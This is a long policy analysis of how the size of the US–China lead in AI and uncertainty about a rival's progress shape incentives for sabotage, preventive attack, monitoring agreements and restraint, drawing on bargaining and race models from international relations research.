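The size of a lead in months doesn't always match its size in points. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, three more than Epoch found. Most Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so estimates of China's lag are also uncertain by about three months.

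These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies use their best systems internally for three months longer than Chinese companies do before release, a public gap of five months means a real gap of eight. If a Chinese company holds its best system back for longer, the real gap is smaller than the public one. Benchmark scores don't measure how many copies each side can run or how well its armed forces can use them. A company's own figures may also overstate its model's performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the American centre's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested.

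A reasonable range for the public gap in late 2026 is therefore four to nine months. If progress sped up tenfold and the lead stayed the same length, it would equal between three and seven and a half years of progress at today's pace. If both countries sped up tenfold, the lead would shrink to between 12 and 27 days. Misjudging what a rival has in its laboratories by three months matters fairly little today, but after a tenfold speed-up the same error would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

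## Which side feels pressure under a narrow or a wide lead

Either the leader or the follower could have more reason to act when the lead is four to nine months, which is roughly the lead estimated from public models in late 2026. The follower may want to stop the leader from getting too far ahead to catch, because it expects to be at the leader's mercy afterwards. The leader may want to keep its current advantage by stopping the follower from catching up. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both a government that sees its rival about to win the race to AGI and one that wins the race itself and then faces challengers.

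A narrow lead gives the leader little time to use its advantage, which is a reason to hurry or to slow the follower down. But it also lets the follower hope to catch up by ordinary means, such as research, more chips and copying, so the follower has less reason to take risks. Which effect matters more depends on how long the leader needs to turn better AI into something the follower can't undo.

### Comparing the lead with the time needed to use it

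Suppose A reaches superintelligence before B and then needs some time, its conversion time, to secure a lasting advantage. If A's lead is longer than its conversion time, A secures its advantage before B catches up, so B has a motive to interfere with A. If the lead is shorter, B catches up first, so A has a motive to interfere with B. To change the result, the side with the motive must delay the other by at least the difference between the lead and the conversion time.

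In the earlier weapons example, a new generation of weapons took 8 months to design, build and deploy when AI made factories and deployment ten times faster, and 31 months when it made them only two or three times faster. Suppose that one such generation would give A a lasting advantage, and that B could resist once it had superintelligence too. Here, a narrow lead is six months and a wide lead is 24 months.

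| Case | What happens first | Whose window is open | When it closes | Action it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, narrow lead | B catches up, 2 months before A finishes | A's, though B may believe it is B's | 6 months after A reaches superintelligence | Quick sabotage |
| Fast takeoff, wide lead | A finishes, 16 months before B catches up | B's | 8 months after A reaches superintelligence | Repeated sabotage or war, prepared early |
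| Slow takeoff, narrow lead | B catches up, 25 months before A finishes | A's in theory, but it is hardly worth using | 6 months after A reaches superintelligence | Ordinary competition |
| Slow takeoff, wide lead | B catches up, 7 months before A finishes | A's | 24 months after A reaches superintelligence | Export controls, begun early |

The follower, B, is in the worst position when takeoff is fast and the lead is wide. If B needs ten months to respond, it must start two months before A reaches superintelligence to act at all. A single attack that set A back three months would leave B 13 months short. B would need about six such attacks over nearly two years, and A would hardly tolerate that. A wide lead therefore gives B a stronger motive to act but makes it harder for B to achieve anything by acting. B's leaders might resign themselves to A's rise or turn to something far more violent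 than sabotage.

With a fast takeoff and a narrow lead, A would have to delay B by only a little over two months to make its advantage last, which makes sabotage tempting. But the lead and the conversion time are so close that the two governments may disagree about who will finish first. If B's leaders think A needs five months instead of eight, they expect A to finish a month before they catch up, and they believe their own time to act is running out. Both sides could then feel pressure. A mistake about how close the rival is would have a similar effect. RAND suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

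In a slow takeoff with a narrow lead, neither side has much reason for a confrontation. A would have to hold B back for more than two years to protect a six-month lead. In a slow takeoff with a wide lead, A needs to delay B by only a little over seven months and has far more time to arrange it. Export controls that take two years to work could be enough if A introduced them before it reached superintelligence.

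B's motive returns in the slow case if A's lead grows beyond 31 months. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman consider this route to dominance unlikely because losing states would see it coming and could step in long before it happened, and because the gains from gradual progress would probably spread across borders.

All these results depend on the conversion time. If AI sped up research but not factories or deployment, conversion would take about six years, and B would catch up first in all four cases. If a nuclear deterrent would survive any new weapon, as Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, A would never complete the conversion, and either side would gain much less from preventive action.

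### Calming the follower or widening the lead

A could try to reassure B instead of racing to finish. Patell and Guest point out that a follower expecting to close the gap needs to trust the leader's restraint only until it catches up. In the table, that period is six months with the narrow lead and two years with the wide one.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why the longer promise is harder to believe. First, what A would lose by breaking its word may seem trivial compared with what it could gain from overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had that power. Second, the people in charge may change, or power may change their aims, so even a sincere promise doesn't tell B much about what A's government will want later.

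A leader can also try to widen its lead. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power limits Chinese laboratories' ability to keep up, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models on a large scale. If so, closing those routes would increase the American lead. (Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit commercially.)

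Whether a wider lead makes conflict less likely depends on takeoff speed. In the fast case, widening the lead from six months to 24 removes A's fear that B will catch up in time. But A would now finish first, so B has reason to be afraid. In the slow case, A still has the motive for preventive action after the same change, but it needs to delay B by a further seven months instead of 25.

### Burdette and Demelash on the probability of war

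Burdette and Demelash compare the leader's and follower's motives directly. Import AI reports that they use four main variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" here includes excessive demands a rival might make once it is stronger, so leaders who don't expect a war can still have a motive to start one.

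Burdette and Demelash apply these variables to three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to military action. They judge war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war". It still describes only war as unlikely, so limited strikes could be more probable.

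Their account of when leaders might "roll the iron dice" helps explain why they consider war unlikely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the enemy who gains from this is committed to destroying them, that force can prevent the shift, and that they can use force without starting a general war. If each belief had an even chance of forming and the four were independent, leaders would hold all of them about 6% of the time.

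The beliefs probably aren't independent, though. Leaders who are convinced that waiting means ruin may persuade themselves that force will work, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. The true figure could then be well above the product. But leaders who doubt that AGI matters much have no reason to consider the other three beliefs.

How quickly AGI spreads through the economy and the armed forces also matters in their analysis. If it spreads slowly, leaders may feel they have time to catch up and are not facing permanent inferiority. This is close to comparing the lead with conversion time, since slow diffusion is one reason conversion takes long.

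They also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that a preventive attack would be harder to carry out and achieve less. This would make a rival less tempted to attack, but the protected state may also become less afraid of retaliation against its own AI programme. If the leader, A, could protect its infrastructure and the follower, B, could not, B's motive to attack would weaken but A's might not.

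### Whether a monopolist is really more likely to attack

The size of the possible losses seems to count against the finding that war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly. A follower facing a decisive strategic advantage could lose its independence, while a leader that loses its monopoly may only end up with an equal, which is roughly what the United States expected when it let its nuclear advantage fade. If each side cared only about how much it could lose, the follower should be more willing to fight.

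But the leader would probably be more certain about the stakes. Before anyone has AGI, its effect on power is a forecast, and a follower's leaders may not believe it. A government that already has AGI has seen what it can do and can better judge what a rival would gain from it. In the earlier bargaining example, B fought only if it thought the chance of a sharp fall in its strength was above one in three. A government with AGI could pass that threshold much more easily than one that had only read predictions.

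The leader may also need a shorter delay from an attack. In three of the four cases above, B catches up before A has finished, so A is the one that gains from a delay. The smallest delay that would help A is about two months, while B needs 16 in the one case where it has the motive. These results depend on the assumed figures. If conversion took only three months, B would have the motive in a fast takeoff even when it was just six months behind. The finding is therefore more convincing if better AI leads to military power slowly.

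The holder of a monopoly also has alternatives to force. A could offer B access to AGI in return for limits on B's own programme. This option makes war to preserve a monopoly less likely, though B would have to depend on a system that A could switch off. A follower without AGI has less to offer and may have to rely on threats.

LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a more aggressive version of the leader's motive, in which the leader wants to exploit its AGI monopoly as well as preserve it. A country that alone had AGI might be able to defeat all the others, which could tempt it to launch a war of conquest before they got AGI too. This motive depends on AGI producing usable military power very quickly, which is doubtful because weapons take time to build and deploy.

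Nuclear history gives the finding some support. In the early 1960s the United States, already a nuclear power, considered crippling China's nuclear programme to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. But neither target had nuclear weapons. Against a stronger rival, the Soviet Union, the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking. An AI contest between the United States and China would be more like the Soviet case, and fear of retaliation could restrain both sides whatever their motives.

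### Why a race might provoke the follower

Katzke and Futerman think the main danger comes from the side that is falling behind. They argue that racing is self-defeating if two assumptions are true: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They don't defend these assumptions, but they think anyone who urges the United States to race must accept them.

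An American system that could prevent nuclear retaliation would threaten the survival of China and Russia as independent powers. An all-out attack on the United States would be just as dangerous for them. But they might judge that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, and prefer the risk of escalation to permanent defeat.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of preventive war only if one of three conditions held. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which they think is implausible for such a large project. Or its rivals might believe they had a good enough chance of winning the race. That would require a very close race, which would leave almost no time to make the technology safe.

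If rivals can steal American research, they may keep pace, and the United States gains little from racing. Better security could protect the American lead, but rivals would then lose a way to catch up and have more reason to attack.

The argument is weaker where it relies on a rival's awareness staying fixed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will monitor American AI closely. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore stay calm at first and change their minds halfway through a takeoff. A race that looked safe when the United States entered it could then become dangerous.

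Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game shows that the logic is easy for players to follow, but it is weak evidence of how governments would act, because the players didn't face the consequences of war.

Their conclusion looks very different from Burdette and Demelash's, but the two can be consistent. Suppose a follower's leaders would attack half the time if they became convinced, while they could still act, that losing the race means permanent defeat. If there is a 10% chance that they become convinced in time, the overall chance of an attack is only 5%.

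Katzke and Futerman assume that states will see superintelligence as decisive, while Burdette and Demelash argue that leaders may or may not form such a belief. The two studies also differ in subject, because AGI as Burdette and Demelash define it need not threaten a nuclear deterrent as quickly as the superintelligence Katzke and Futerman discuss. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

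Katzke and Futerman think both states would prefer restraint if each could trust the other. They illustrate this with a "trust dilemma", in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

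*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which states race to deploy AGI even when they expect a net loss from doing so, because being second would be worse. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to help, since they don't change those payoffs. If the model is right, a follower's hope of catching up may keep it from attacking but still draw both sides into a dangerous race.

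### A leader that fears being overtaken

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers what the United States should do if China seems about to reach AGI. It describes four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines the choices that would follow, without predicting when or whether it will arrive.

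Stokes recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out at what point and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented this as a call to start preparing drills. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes includes force among the options but warns that it would be the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war.

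He also gives caveats that weaken the case for acting early. AGI would bring geopolitical dominance only if a state could apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this could sometimes be unworkable. He is also unsure whether China is in a race for AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

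The phases could also blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a distinct, observable moment. American officials would then have trouble telling whether China was about to reach AGI. Stokes recommends a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and when leading systems pass important levels of performance. Without one, officials couldn't reliably time an intervention for just before China reached AGI.

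Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. If American agencies could do that within a few months, coming second might be tolerable, and early force would look less necessary. It would look necessary only if officials believed that China was about to reach AGI and that its advantage would become permanent before the United States could copy the technology.

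Stokes pairs these preparations with efforts to keep American technology from aiding China's AI development and with diplomatic channels to Beijing. He expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and thinks policymakers will have to manage both. The intervention exercise might show American officials how hard a useful attack would be, but it would need careful handling, because Chinese leaders who learned of it might decide to hide their progress or prepare to strike first.

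## Not knowing how close a rival is

If Chinese leaders hid their progress, American officials would be largely guessing when they decided whether to intervene. Any state watching a rival's AI programme has some version of this problem. Its leaders may not know whether the rival is trying to gain a decisive advantage, how far the rival's work has got, or how capable the rival's systems must become before their own state can no longer stop or resist it.

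Each kind of ignorance can start a crisis at a different moment. If B doesn't know whether A is trying, a rumour or a defector's story may be enough to start one, even if A has no such programme. If B knows that A is trying but not how far it has got, the crisis comes when B's analysts estimate that little time is left, which may be years too early or a few months too late. If B doesn't know where the threshold lies, the crisis may come when its leaders change their minds about what AI can do, even if A's systems haven't improved.

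A can do least about uncertainty over the threshold. It can let inspectors examine its systems, but it can't tell them how capable a system must be to defeat a nuclear deterrent, because A doesn't know that either. Spies can't learn it from A for the same reason. Oscar Delaney writes in the IAPS essay that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its current development.

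These errors add up. Suppose B needs ten months to respond and its best guess is that A will cross the threshold in 24 months. B could then wait 14 months before starting. If its estimate of A's progress might be wrong by six months, a cautious government would start after eight months. If its estimate of the threshold might be wrong by another six, it would start after two. If B relied on its best guess, A could cross the threshold after 12 months, two months before B planned to start.

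### When a rival may be arming in secret

In the bargaining models described earlier, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), study shifts that a state chooses to bring about by arming. Their model has four steps:

1. A decides whether to pay a cost k for a military programme. If nobody stops it, the programme raises A's share of what the two states are disputing by Δ in the next period.
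2. B looks for the programme. If there is one, B finds it with probability p. B never gets a false alarm, but finding nothing doesn't prove that A has no programme.
3. B either attacks, which ends any programme, or offers A a peaceful division.
4. If B has not attacked, any new strength arrives and A can demand better terms.

If war would cost B more than the shift in power, B lets A grow in peace. If the programme would cost A more than it could gain, A doesn't start one. The interesting case is the one in which both war and the programme could pay. B then attacks whenever it finds a programme, so A gains only if B misses it, which happens with probability 1 − p. The gain arrives one period later, so it is worth δΔ today. A does not invest, and peace holds, if

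(1 − p)δΔ ≤ k.

(The attack itself adds nothing to A's losses here, because B's peaceful offers already leave A no better off than war would. A government that had more to lose from war would be easier to deter.)

With δ = 0.9 and k = 0.05, B must detect a programme about 86% of the time if the gain is 0.4, and about 93% of the time if it is 0.8. Doubling the gain halves the chance of concealment that B can tolerate, from about 14% to about 7%.

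If B can see everything, A never invests, however large the gain. This differs from the earlier result that large, fast shifts are the most dangerous, because here A chooses the shift and B can watch it do so. A large shift makes B's threat to attack more believable, so A holds back.

Problems arise when B's detection is poor. Suppose B would find only half of all programmes and the gain is again 0.4. If B never attacked without evidence, A would invest, because its expected gain of 0.18 is well above the cost of 0.05. But if A were certain to invest, B would attack without waiting for evidence, and A would have wasted its money. In the model's equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. B attacks in 72% of the cases in which it finds nothing, just often enough to cancel A's expected profit. That figure depends on the chosen numbers and is not a forecast, but it shows how far poor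 detection can push a government towards attacking on suspicion.

How strongly B must suspect a hidden programme before it attacks depends on how much worse war is for B than a peaceful deal. If war would leave B worse off by 0.09, B is willing to attack once it puts the probability of a programme at 0.09/0.36, or one in four. At that threshold, three in four of the attacks B makes without evidence hit a state that had no programme. If war left B worse off by only 0.036, nine in ten would. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it against a rival that isn't arming.

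### Iraq in 2003

Their example of a mistaken war is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government couldn't rule out that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear programme. It thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be very dangerous, and it expected to win easily. Given those beliefs, a modest suspicion was enough for it to invade. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

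In the months before the war, international inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted, but Washington did not trust their findings enough to wait. Iraq also had a reason not to be fully open. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

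Debs and Monteiro interpret the invasion of Iraq as a gamble that made sense given what American leaders believed. This interpretation is open to doubt because leaders who wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons could have used the same uncertain intelligence as a justification, and the model can't distinguish that case from a sincere gamble. The war also cost far more than its planners expected, and a government with a realistic estimate would have needed much stronger suspicion before attacking.

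### Estimating the time left

A government that has found a programme still has to decide when to attack it. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that is developing nuclear weapons and a rival that sees its progress only occasionally. In the model, the rival usually watches without attacking until it thinks the bomb is imminent.

In their model, A's programme has an early stage and a late stage. In each period, A moves from the early stage to the late one with probability ε, and from the late stage to a bomb with probability λ. B sometimes learns which stage A has reached. If A is in the late stage, B attacks at once. If A is still in the early stage, B's worry drops to zero and starts to build again. Otherwise, B has to judge A's stage by how long it has gone without news.

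After n periods without news, and with no bomb so far, the probability that A is in the late stage is

εS/(1 + εS), where S = r + r² + … + rⁿ and r = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε).

The table applies this formula to a programme that has a 10% chance of leaving the early stage in each period.

| Periods without news | Late stage is slow (λ = 0.1) | Late stage is quick (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% |
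| 10 | 50% | 24% |
| 20 | 67% | 26% |

When the late stage is slow, B grows steadily more alarmed even though it learns nothing new about A's work. Suppose B attacks once the probability that A is in the late stage reaches one in three, which happens after five periods. In two out of three such attacks, A is still in the early stage. Waiting is also risky, because without any news there is about an 11% chance that A gets the bomb within those five periods. Chance therefore decides whether the contest ends with a justified attack, a premature attack or A getting the bomb before B expects it.

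When the late stage is quick, B's estimate never rises above 26%, because a programme that had reached the late stage would probably have produced a bomb by now, and in the model everyone would know about it. A government that attacks only when its estimate reaches one in three would therefore never attack without intelligence about the programme. Either it would happen to get that intelligence in time, or its rival would get the bomb first.

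A fast AI takeoff resembles the quick case, so surprise may be more likely than a deliberate attack just before the threshold. But B would have less reassurance than in the nuclear model. A new nuclear power can hide its bomb for a while, but A might hide a superintelligent system that it used only for research, and then the absence of a visible breakthrough would be weak evidence that A hadn't finished. If A could finish without anyone noticing, the probability that it had left the early stage would rise to 41% after five periods and 65% after ten.

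Bas and Coe find that the progress of nuclear programmes, together with intelligence estimates of that progress, explains most dealings between states seeking the bomb and those that might attack them. How close a programme seems to success matters more than whether it exists. They also conclude that delaying nuclear programmes or improving monitoring may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a government that can tell an early programme from a late one can tolerate the early one, which makes starting a programme less dangerous. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that a policy that deters one state may encourage another, so governments have to judge each case separately.

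This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, for whom better detection keeps the peace, because the two models differ in when B attacks. In Debs and Monteiro's model, B attacks as soon as it finds a programme, so A has to hide it from the start. In Bas and Coe's model, B knows it can attack later. Better information discourages A if B will act on it immediately, but may encourage A if B will rely on it to delay an attack.

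The estimated time left also affects when the two sides can make a deal. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous to the state giving up its programme. The other side can enforce a late deal with the threat of immediate conflict, but an early one only with sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme.

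If AI follows this pattern, A has a reason to push close to the threshold before it negotiates. Doing so is much riskier with AI than with a bomb, because the two governments may disagree about what counts as close. A might hold out for a better offer while B is already preparing an attack, or A might cross the threshold by accident while still bargaining.

### Whether it is safer to know

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that rivals aren't always safer when each knows exactly where the other stands. The danger in their model is that a state cuts corners on safety to win a race for a powerful technology and causes an accident that harms everyone.

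Each state has a research capability, which is a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ. Each state then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise causes the disaster. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins without a disaster, where η measures the enmity between the two.

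The result depends on how decisive the race is, which the model represents with a number, m. A higher m means that a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning more. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the better performer a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, that chance approaches 100% for any lead, however small.

Learning how close a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a large gap compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of winning. States that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In a fully decisive race with known positions, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero with a gap of 0.9, 50% with a gap of 0.45, and 90% with a gap of 0.09.

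The formulas for a fully decisive race give the following overall risks of disaster when µ is 3.

| Enmity (η) | Each side knows both capabilities | Each side knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 4% |

Between bitter rivals, knowing each other's position doubles the risk. The danger comes from two states being close in capability when capabilities are public, but from both being weak when capabilities are private, because a strong state expects to win and can take more precautions. If capabilities vary widely, two states are less likely to both be weak than to be close.

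The answer also reverses when the race is less decisive. Cutting corners then adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals are more careful, and their caution grows faster when each knows how close the other is. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes safer once m falls below about 6. If the race is hardly decisive, neither side takes any risk, whatever it knows.

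Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have prevented some of the rush. With Sputnik, information had the opposite effect. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how far the Soviets had got, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

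These cases are better evidence about how hard states compete than about accidents. Speeding up a satellite programme does not necessarily make it dangerous, and South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to race anyway.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. In their model, each state can wait until it understands the technology better. A fairly capable laggard facing a bitter enemy gambles on an unsafe version because it can't win otherwise, and the risk falls when it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up.

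Neither model includes attacks by one state on the other's programme, which matters because the same news could reduce the risk of an accident and increase the risk of an attack. If B learned that A was two years ahead in a fast takeoff, A might feel able to slow down and test its systems properly, but B's leaders would have the strongest motive to interfere. The news is most likely to help if, at the same time, A can show B that it is slowing down.

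### What outsiders can see of AI

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company published hundreds of new mathematical results found by such a model. A government that had tracked only public models would then learn that the frontier was further ahead than it had thought, and the company would have chosen when it found out.

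A rival government still couldn't tell from such results how long the company had been using the model, what its other models could do, or whether skill at mathematics would carry over to designing better AI. The company might also choose not to announce the results. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may reveal its strength to discourage rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953, or conceal it to avoid provoking them.

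Espionage could fill some of the gaps. Delaney argues that China can track American projects because it has a strong interest in doing so and capable intelligence services, American companies probably lack the security to keep those services out, and a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to notice the trend. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. To form that expectation, Chinese leaders would have to interpret the evidence as well as collect it. He concedes that an unexpected breakthrough could still surprise them.

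One policy he lists for people who want China to be able to deter an American race is not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects. But a spy who can see how far a model has got may also be able to steal it, so weak security would both inform B and help it catch up.

Debs and Monteiro's condition looks hard to meet for AI, even with good espionage. If superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage, Δ is very large, so B must detect almost every attempt. The cost k may also be tiny. A secret nuclear weapons programme brings in no money, but a company can sell much of what it learns from building better AI. If an AI programme pays for itself, k is zero or less, and nothing short of certain detection deters it.

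The relevant cost may be the extra expense of secrecy, which could be large. A would have to hide power supplies, chips and researchers, and give up the income from selling its best systems. The condition is therefore easier to meet for a separate secret project than for work inside an ordinary AI company. Work inside an ordinary company is also harder to identify, because B would see a large data centre but not know what A was using it for.

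### Proving that nothing is hidden

A could try to calm B by letting B check what A is doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published on War on the Rocks, describes how hard that would be. It begins with the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

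According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, not technical calculations. The difference can still matter a good deal. If each inspection independently has a 30% chance of catching a hidden programme, three inspections catch it 66% of the time and seven catch it 92%. In the earlier numerical example, seven would be enough to deter a gain of 0.4, but not quite a gain of 0.8.

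Assuming independence is optimistic for AI. If A leaves one data centre off the list it gives inspectors, they will never find it by revisiting the others. They can use a declared site's records to check what its chips did, but not to rule out chips elsewhere.

Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain amount of computing. A joint body would compare tamper-evident records of chip use with inventories of chips, and ask for access if they didn't match. Data centres are large and need a lot of power, which makes them harder to hide. Special hardware might also prove how a chip had been used without revealing the details of the training. The agreement would give each side warning but not stop either from developing AI.

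The access that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets it could exploit, a problem Daley takes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. If A limits what inspectors see, B remains uncertain. AI that helps B's analysts spot violations also helps them work out A's other secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to any remaining doubt and demand still more access.

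Daley also accepts that monitoring can't make either side want restraint. Both sides might want warning if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. But if a large lead would bring lasting dominance, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring, because warning would help its rival stop it. Inspections would then be hardest to arrange when B most needed a high chance of detection. Agreeing on them early, while each government still doubts that it will lead, would partly solve this problem.

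### When doubt leads to fear and when to caution

RAND points out that uncertainty can either increase the pressure to act or encourage caution. Which it does probably depends on what leaders believed before. If B's leaders had been confident that A was three years from the threshold, learning that it might be six months away would frighten them. If they had been confident that A would cross it within a year, learning that it might take five would give them a reason to wait.

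New doubts about the size of the danger could also push a government toward war or away from it. A government that had dismissed superintelligence might raise its estimate above the one-in-three probability at which B fought in the earlier bargaining example, while one that had been certain of defeat might lower its estimate below that threshold. The volume by Kreps and colleagues also treats the ambiguous period before AGI as a danger in itself.

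Import AI draws a dilemma from research by Burdette and Demelash: if leaders who believe AGI will have decisive effects are the most likely to attack, should experts explain those effects to them or hope they pay little attention? Leaving leaders uninformed could fail suddenly, because a public breakthrough might convince them within days, before they had a plan or a channel to the rival government. Explaining both what AGI might do and how uncertain its military value is would alarm some sceptical officials, but it could also restrain those who already think defeat is certain.

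## Gradual progress and the missing moment to act

A public breakthrough might convince B's leaders within days that they are in danger, but there may never be one. If A's systems get slightly better every week, B could watch for years, grow more worried all the time and never reach a day on which attacking looked better than waiting. Some analysts see this as a reason to expect peace. Their argument has three premises:

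1. A government takes preventive action only when it recognises some event as the moment to act.
2. Continuous progress provides no such event.
3. Each step forward is too small to justify the risks of war.

If all three are true, A may cross the threshold without B's leaders ever deciding to let it.

Suppose A needs 50 monthly steps to reach the threshold. B loses 2 units of security with each step and would lose 40 in a war to stop A. If B's officials compare only the latest step with a war, they choose peace every month, and B loses 100 units over the 50 steps, more than it would have lost in the war.

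They are making a mistake, because they should compare the war with all the losses still to come. In the earlier bargaining example, a sufficiently patient B did this and fought at the start of a gradual decline. But leaders who count all these losses may still keep putting war off. If there is a 10% chance each month that A's programme will stall by itself, then by waiting another month B avoids an expected 4 in war costs and loses only 2. B should therefore wait until the last month in which an attack would still work, but it doesn't know which month that is. If it is month 30 and B's analysts think it is month 40, B will wait too long even though each delay looked sensible.

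### Salami tactics

The economist Thomas Schelling described the general problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966) under the name "salami tactics", which means taking in thin slices what a rival would fight to keep if it were taken all at once. His example is a child whose parents forbid him to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They never gave him permission, but no move seemed different enough from the one before to punish.

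Salami tactics can also fail suddenly. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, and occupied Prague in March 1939. Britain and France accepted each step, then promised to defend Poland and went to war when he invaded it. They had changed their view of where the steps were leading, although Poland was not obviously worth more to them than Czechoslovakia had been. A government that has tolerated many small steps may therefore fight over one that is no bigger than the others.

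Schelling's remedy, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is to divide the threat into small pieces too. A state can show early that it is serious by imposing a small penalty for each small step, rather than threatening one terrible punishment for crossing some distant line. Mild preventive action works this way and needs no dramatic trigger, so the lack of one is mainly an obstacle to using force. For example, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

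AI progress differs from salami tactics because the steps need not be part of a plan. A's companies improve their systems a little at a time because research usually works that way and because they can sell most of the improvements. B can't infer from this pattern that A is trying to dominate it.

### Mazarr's objection to threatened sabotage

In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr criticises MAIM, the strategy of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. To carry out the threat, a state would have to know when its rival had gone too far, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

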